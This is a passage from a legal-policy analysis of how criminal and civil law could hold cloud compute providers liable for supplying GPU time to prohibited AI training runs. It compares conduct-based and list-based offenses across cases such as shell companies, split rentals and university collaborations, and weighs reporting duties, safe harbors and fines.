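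| A listed developer rents 95,000 GPU-hours from each of 20 providers for one prohibited run | Guilty if the provider knows about the run | Not guilty | Guilty if the provider knows about the run |
| A university gives a listed developer 150,000 GPU-hours in 90 days for joint weather research | Not guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |

### An unlisted start-up that discloses its run

A list works worst for the start-up. The provider knows everything that would make the lease blameworthy, but a designation-based offense doesn't apply until officials have listed the start-up, which would probably be too late. The run could pass the limit within weeks, and an American developer would normally be entitled to a hearing before being listed. An emergency listing would be faster, but only if someone told officials about the run, and the provider would lose a customer by reporting it.

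A list therefore needs a reporting duty alongside it. ControlAI's bill requires every supplier of computing power to tell the government if it "knows or suspects" that a customer is using its chips in connection with an offense. The bill also requires the government to publish guidance on which signs should make a supplier suspicious.

The conduct-based offense is easy to apply here because the start-up has been so frank. Suppose instead that it describes a run of 2 × 10²⁴ operations, admits that it has no authorization, and says its lawyers think an exception for medical research applies. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on people who unknowingly work for criminals through AI agents, quotes the English rule that an aider must "at least know the essential matters which constitute the principal offence." The rule comes from Johnson v. Youden, a 1950 case about solicitors whose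 client had sold a house for more than the legal maximum. The solicitors who didn't know about the extra payment were not guilty of aiding the sale.

Under a similar rule, the compute provider would have to know the run's size and that it was unauthorized, and it knows both. Whether the medical exception applies is mostly a legal question, so a mistake about it would probably be no defense. A provider that trusted its customer's lawyers is probably the most sympathetic supplier that the conduct-based offense would catch. Drafters could protect such a provider by having the regulator issue a certificate for each excepted run, so the provider would only need to check the certificate.

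### A listed developer that rents only for its chatbot

The designation-based offense makes this provider a criminal even though its GPUs train nothing. That is an error only if the lease frees no other chips for prohibited training, in which case the provider has helped run the chatbot and nothing else.

When the list-based offense is misapplied, the provider can still check the list and refuse the customer, and the chatbot's users lose the most. When the conduct-based offense is misapplied, a supplier may be prosecuted for misjudging a customer. A legislature could reasonably consider the loss of a chatbot less serious than a wrongful conviction, although the loss might be more serious for a hospital that depends on the developer's model.

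Officials could limit the damage by attaching terms to a listing. For example, they could let a cloud company run the developer's finished model on its own platform. Prosecutors still wouldn't need to prove how anyone had used the chips. Because such terms wouldn't prevent substitution, officials should be much more willing to offer them to a developer with few chips of its own.

### Shell companies and resellers

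If a shell company deceives the provider completely, none of the three offenses applies to the provider, and none should. A provider that knows about the run but not the owner commits the conduct-based offense, and one that knows about the owner but not the run commits the designation-based offense. The combined offense requires knowledge of both, so the developer can protect its supplier from that charge by hiding either fact. If prosecutors could prove knowledge of the run in half of cases and knowledge of the owner's listing in half, and the two were unrelated, they could prove both in only a quarter.

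The people who set up the shell are more blameworthy than a provider they fooled, and a law could punish them for concealment. ControlAI's bill makes giving false information an offense, but the maximum of two years in prison is low next to the life sentence for facilitating superintelligence. The offense may also miss the most important case, a customer who lies to a provider, because it covers information given under the bill's monitoring duties, which fall on suppliers.

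If the designation-based offense covers only supply *to* a listed developer, a provider could lawfully lease to an unlisted reseller even if it knew that the developer was the reseller's only customer. Adding "directly or indirectly" to the statute would close that gap, and the provider would still be guilty only if it knew who the final customer was.

It is harder to make the provider find out who is using its computing power. ControlAI's bill would have the largest suppliers keep a register of the people they supply with computing power, but a provider that sells to a reseller could enter only the reseller's name. The reseller would have to keep its own register only if the government designated it too. The bill tells the government to start with suppliers that have a large national share, so a small reseller could easily go undesignated for years. A better rule might require any reseller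 to identify each customer that uses more than 100,000 GPU-hours in 90 days, and forbid providers to supply resellers that won't.

### Twenty small rentals

A listed developer that rents 95,000 GPU-hours from each of 20 providers gets 1.9 million in total without any provider crossing the designation-based threshold. That is enough for a prohibited run even at low efficiency, at least if the run is mostly reinforcement learning.

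Lowering the threshold to 10,000 GPU-hours would force the developer to find 190 providers, but it would also make a lease of five chips a potential felony. The threshold also has to be low enough to cover the smallest run that the law prohibits. Scher and colleagues' draft bans using more than 10²³ operations to modify an existing model, and a run of that size takes only 80,000 to 190,000 GPU-hours at the same efficiencies. A single provider could support such a run while staying below a threshold of 100,000.

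The draft agreement includes a rule to stop developers from splitting up their computing. Clusters of up to 16 H100s are exempt from monitoring only if nobody networks them into a larger cluster, rotates chips among sites to defeat monitoring or uses them for prohibited training. By Scher and colleagues' optimistic estimate, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Twenty-four such clusters could do it in a month if they worked together without losing speed. The rule is therefore necessary, but governments could enforce it only if they found the clusters.

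A regulator could add up reports from every provider to catch a customer that splits its rentals among them, but the threshold for reporting would have to be an absolute amount of compute. Under ControlAI's bill, regulated suppliers regularly report each customer that uses more than a set proportion of the supplier's capacity. Over 90 days, 95,000 GPU-hours are equivalent to 44 H100s running continuously, or 0.044% of the capacity of a provider with 100,000 of them. A customer could take that much from each of many large providers without appearing in any regular report. A harmless customer of a tiny provider, meanwhile, might appear in every report that provider files. The government could still find the first customer by requesting the full registers, but only if it had some reason to look.

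Punishing the customer for splitting a lease among providers may work better than punishing the providers. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and breaking up a deposit to avoid the report is a separate crime. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove that the defendant knew this was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year. A similar compute offense would apply to the developer that arranged the 20 leases, and the providers would not need to know about each other.

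Thresholds also affect how providers organize their data centers. The November 2026 export rule adds up computing power across linked data centers, and Morrison Foerster has already suggested that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they sell to covered customers from the rest. That might make records easier to check, but a provider could also separate its sites mainly to stay below the threshold.

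### A university that works with a listed developer

The weather project is lawful, and the university may have chosen the developer for its expertise rather than its politics or plans. The designation-based offense applies anyway, because the university knows the developer is listed and supplies it with more than 100,000 GPU-hours. If the developer had used 90,000 for the same harmless research, the university would have committed no crime.

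It isn't always clear who receives the computing power. If the developer's engineers log in and start their own jobs, the university is supplying the developer. If university staff run every job and both sides publish the results, the developer may never use the cluster. A statute could define supply as giving someone control over what the chips do, which would protect most ordinary research. However, a listed developer could then send its code to a friendly laboratory and have a graduate student run it. Researchers with jobs at both institutions are another problem, because a professor who works two days a week for the developer may use the same university account on all five working days.

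An offense limited to computing power wouldn't restrict other academic work, so professors could still teach the developer's staff or write papers with them. Some proposals go much further. In a LessWrong post, MIRI describes "do-not-assist" rules that would make it unlawful to "fund, host, supervise, teach, publish, equip, or otherwise enable" banned research anywhere. Applying the words "teach" and "publish" to an American university would invite a First Amendment challenge, and *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* wouldn't settle it, because that ruling concerned foreign terrorist groups.

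The conduct-based offense suits universities much better. It does not cover the weather project, but it does cover a professor who knowingly lends the cluster for a prohibited run in exchange for co-authorship of the resulting paper. If a legislature also wanted a list, it could let universities apply for permission to give a named project a fixed number of GPU-hours.

### Errors, proof and evasion

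| | Conduct-based | Designation-based | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty suppliers it misses | Those that take care not to ask | Those that knowingly supply an unlisted developer's run or a small part of a listed developer's run | Those that know only one of the two facts |
| Innocent suppliers it catches | Few, mainly those that misunderstand an exception | Those that support only a listed developer's lawful work | Very few |
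| What prosecutors must prove | Knowledge of the planned use, and that the training would be prohibited | The amount supplied, the listing and knowledge of the listing | Everything in the conduct-based offense, plus the listing and knowledge of it |
| Easiest evasion | The customer lies about its purpose | The customer rents under a new name or splits its order | Either |
| Effect on lawful customers | Questions about their plans | Loss of service for listed developers, and delays for customers with unclear owners | Fewest refusals |

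The questions in the conduct-based column could harm lawful customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to AI developers and also build their own models, so a developer that describes its next training run to a provider may be telling a competitor. Checking a permit instead would avoid most of this problem, because the developer would disclose its plans to the regulator and the provider would see only a permit number and the amount of computing allowed.

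The combined offense would convict the fewest innocent suppliers, but mostly because it would convict so few people. It could suit a country that wants to imprison suppliers only in extreme cases, such as when a provider helps a notorious developer finish a banned run. It would be a poor choice as the only supplier offense, because it wouldn't cover the provider in the start-up case even if that provider had the customer's plans in writing.

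### When is a list worth its errors?

A list is most useful against a foreign developer that has already completed one prohibited run, owns thousands of chips and refuses to open its records. Officials already know about this developer, so the list isn't too late. If the developer leased computing power to run a chatbot, that would probably free its own chips for training. Prosecutors could rarely prove what a particular lease was for, and American courts can't do much to the developer directly. A list also gives providers clear notice, since they need only a name and a meter reading to know what the law forbids.

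Such a developer will probably rent through shell companies, but this takes time and money, and providers may cut off the account without warning when they discover who is really renting. Some providers will also be careless enough to leave evidence that they knew.

The argument is much weaker for an American developer with no chips of its own. A judge can order it to stop a run, and its existing providers can cut it off if it breaks the terms of its leases. Fungibility gives little reason to shut down its chatbot as well. Here the list's main advantage is sparing prosecutors some work, which hardly justifies imprisoning people for supplying a lawful service.

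Defenders of the list could answer that a crime offers no protection if prosecutors can't prove it. Conduct-based cases depend on candid emails, talkative customers and undercover agents, and providers will quickly learn to write less down. This objection has some force, but a supplier offense succeeds whenever a provider refuses to supply a prohibited run, whether or not anyone goes to prison. Whether providers find out enough to refuse therefore matters more than the number of convictions.

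### Making providers ask

The conduct-based offense has a serious weakness here because, under it alone, asking about a customer's plans never helps a provider unless not asking would amount to willful blindness. Suppose that two providers compete for the 2,000-GPU lease, the developer plans a prohibited run, and only one provider asks about the plans. If the developer answers honestly, the provider that asked has to refuse and gives up $3.9 million a month in rent, while the other signs the lease and commits no crime. If the developer lies, neither provider is guilty, but the one that asked has paid to do so.

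Legislators could respond by requiring the questions. Several proposals already do something similar:

- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have large providers verify any customer above a compute threshold, log its use, report suspicious activity and turn away unverified customers. Regulators would inspect the providers' records.
- A draft bill by Representative Josh Gottheimer (2026) would have American cloud companies determine whether certain foreign entities are using data centers in the United States to train AI models.
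- California's S.B. 1047, which never became law, would have placed duties on compute providers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that two later state laws, California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE, cover only developers.

Gottheimer's draft would require providers to ask about both the customer and the training, so a provider that complied would collect much of the evidence needed for a combined offense. Inspections matter at least as much as the questions, because without them a provider with no interest in the answers could let every customer leave the form blank.

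ControlAI's bill has a gap of this kind. A regulated supplier must record in a register what each customer will use the computing power for, but only "so far as is known to the provider." A supplier that never asks could truthfully write "unknown" for every customer. Deleting those words and requiring suppliers to ask would make the register much more useful.

The bill tries to deal with ignorance by also punishing recklessness. A person is reckless if their activities carry a substantial risk of facilitating superintelligence and they give the risk too little consideration, or go ahead where a reasonable person wouldn't. But the reasonable person is assumed to have "the same knowledge, expertise, and resources" as the supplier. A supplier therefore still benefits partly from knowing little, although a jury might decide that failing to ask was itself a failure to consider the risk.

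The recklessness offense could also catch many innocent suppliers. The bill presumes a substantial risk wherever someone's activities are materially connected with a significant improvement in certain AI skills, including hacking and persuasion. New models regularly improve at hacking, so a provider that leased chips for one of them might have to rely entirely on arguing that it acted reasonably. An individual convicted of this offense could face life in prison. Individuals can defend themselves partly by showing that they "could not reasonably have known" they were contributing to an offense, but the defense doesn't mention companies.

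### Prison for knowledge, fines for carelessness

A legislature could punish carelessness without treating it as a serious crime. S. 321, a bill that came before the US Congress in 2025, follows the export-control model, with criminal penalties for willful violations and civil penalties for any violation. A compute law could use more steps:

| What the provider did | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Asked the required questions, checked the permit and believed a convincing lie | None |
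| Supplied more than 100,000 GPU-hours without asking | Civil fine |
| Suspected a prohibited run and didn't report it | Larger civil fine |
| Falsified its records to hide a customer or a run | Prison, with a fairly low maximum |
| Knew that the chips would be used for prohibited training | Prison, with a high maximum |

The fines have to be large enough to deter providers from not asking. If the incurious provider makes a 20% profit on the $3.9 million monthly rent, it earns about $790,000 a month from a lease it would have lost by asking. If officials discover one such lease in ten, the fine must exceed $7.9 million, roughly twice the monthly rent, for the expected penalty to outweigh a month's profit. ControlAI's bill requires civil penalties to reflect how serious the failure was and how much it foreseeably added to the risk. Fines under that formula could be too small if officials rarely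 discover violations.

A provider that complies also needs some assurance that it won't be prosecuted for missing something. Compliance may already give it some protection without a special rule. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), a study of child sexual abuse images that users make with AI, argues that following or breaking regulations such as the EU's AI Act can affect whether a court finds that a provider intended to aid the crime. Lawyers could make a similar argument about compute, but a provider deciding whether to sign a lease would want more certainty than one factor in a judge's reasoning can give.

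The law could create a safe harbor that lists the required checks and treats a provider that completed them as innocent unless it actually knew about the prohibited run. The exception for actual knowledge is essential because without it, a sales manager who knew about the run could gain immunity by collecting a completed form. A safe harbor also gives providers a reason to do only the listed checks, so the regulator would have to update the list as customers learned to pass them.

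A provider that reports a suspicious customer but keeps supplying it creates evidence against itself, while one that cuts off every suspicious customer will drop many lawful ones. British money-laundering law offers a possible solution. A bank that suspects a transaction can report it and ask for consent to proceed, and it may go ahead if the authorities don't refuse within seven working days. If they refuse, the bank normally has to wait another 31 days.

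Copying this for compute would protect the provider from prosecution while officials decided, as long as it paused the job. But seven working days are at least nine calendar days, and leaving 2,000 H100s idle that long would cost about $1.2 million in rent. If the suspicion proved wrong, either the provider or a lawful customer would bear that loss unless the government compensated them. A shorter deadline, perhaps 48 hours, would reduce the cost to around $260,000, but the regulator would need engineers on call who could read the report, question the developer and check its permit over a weekend.
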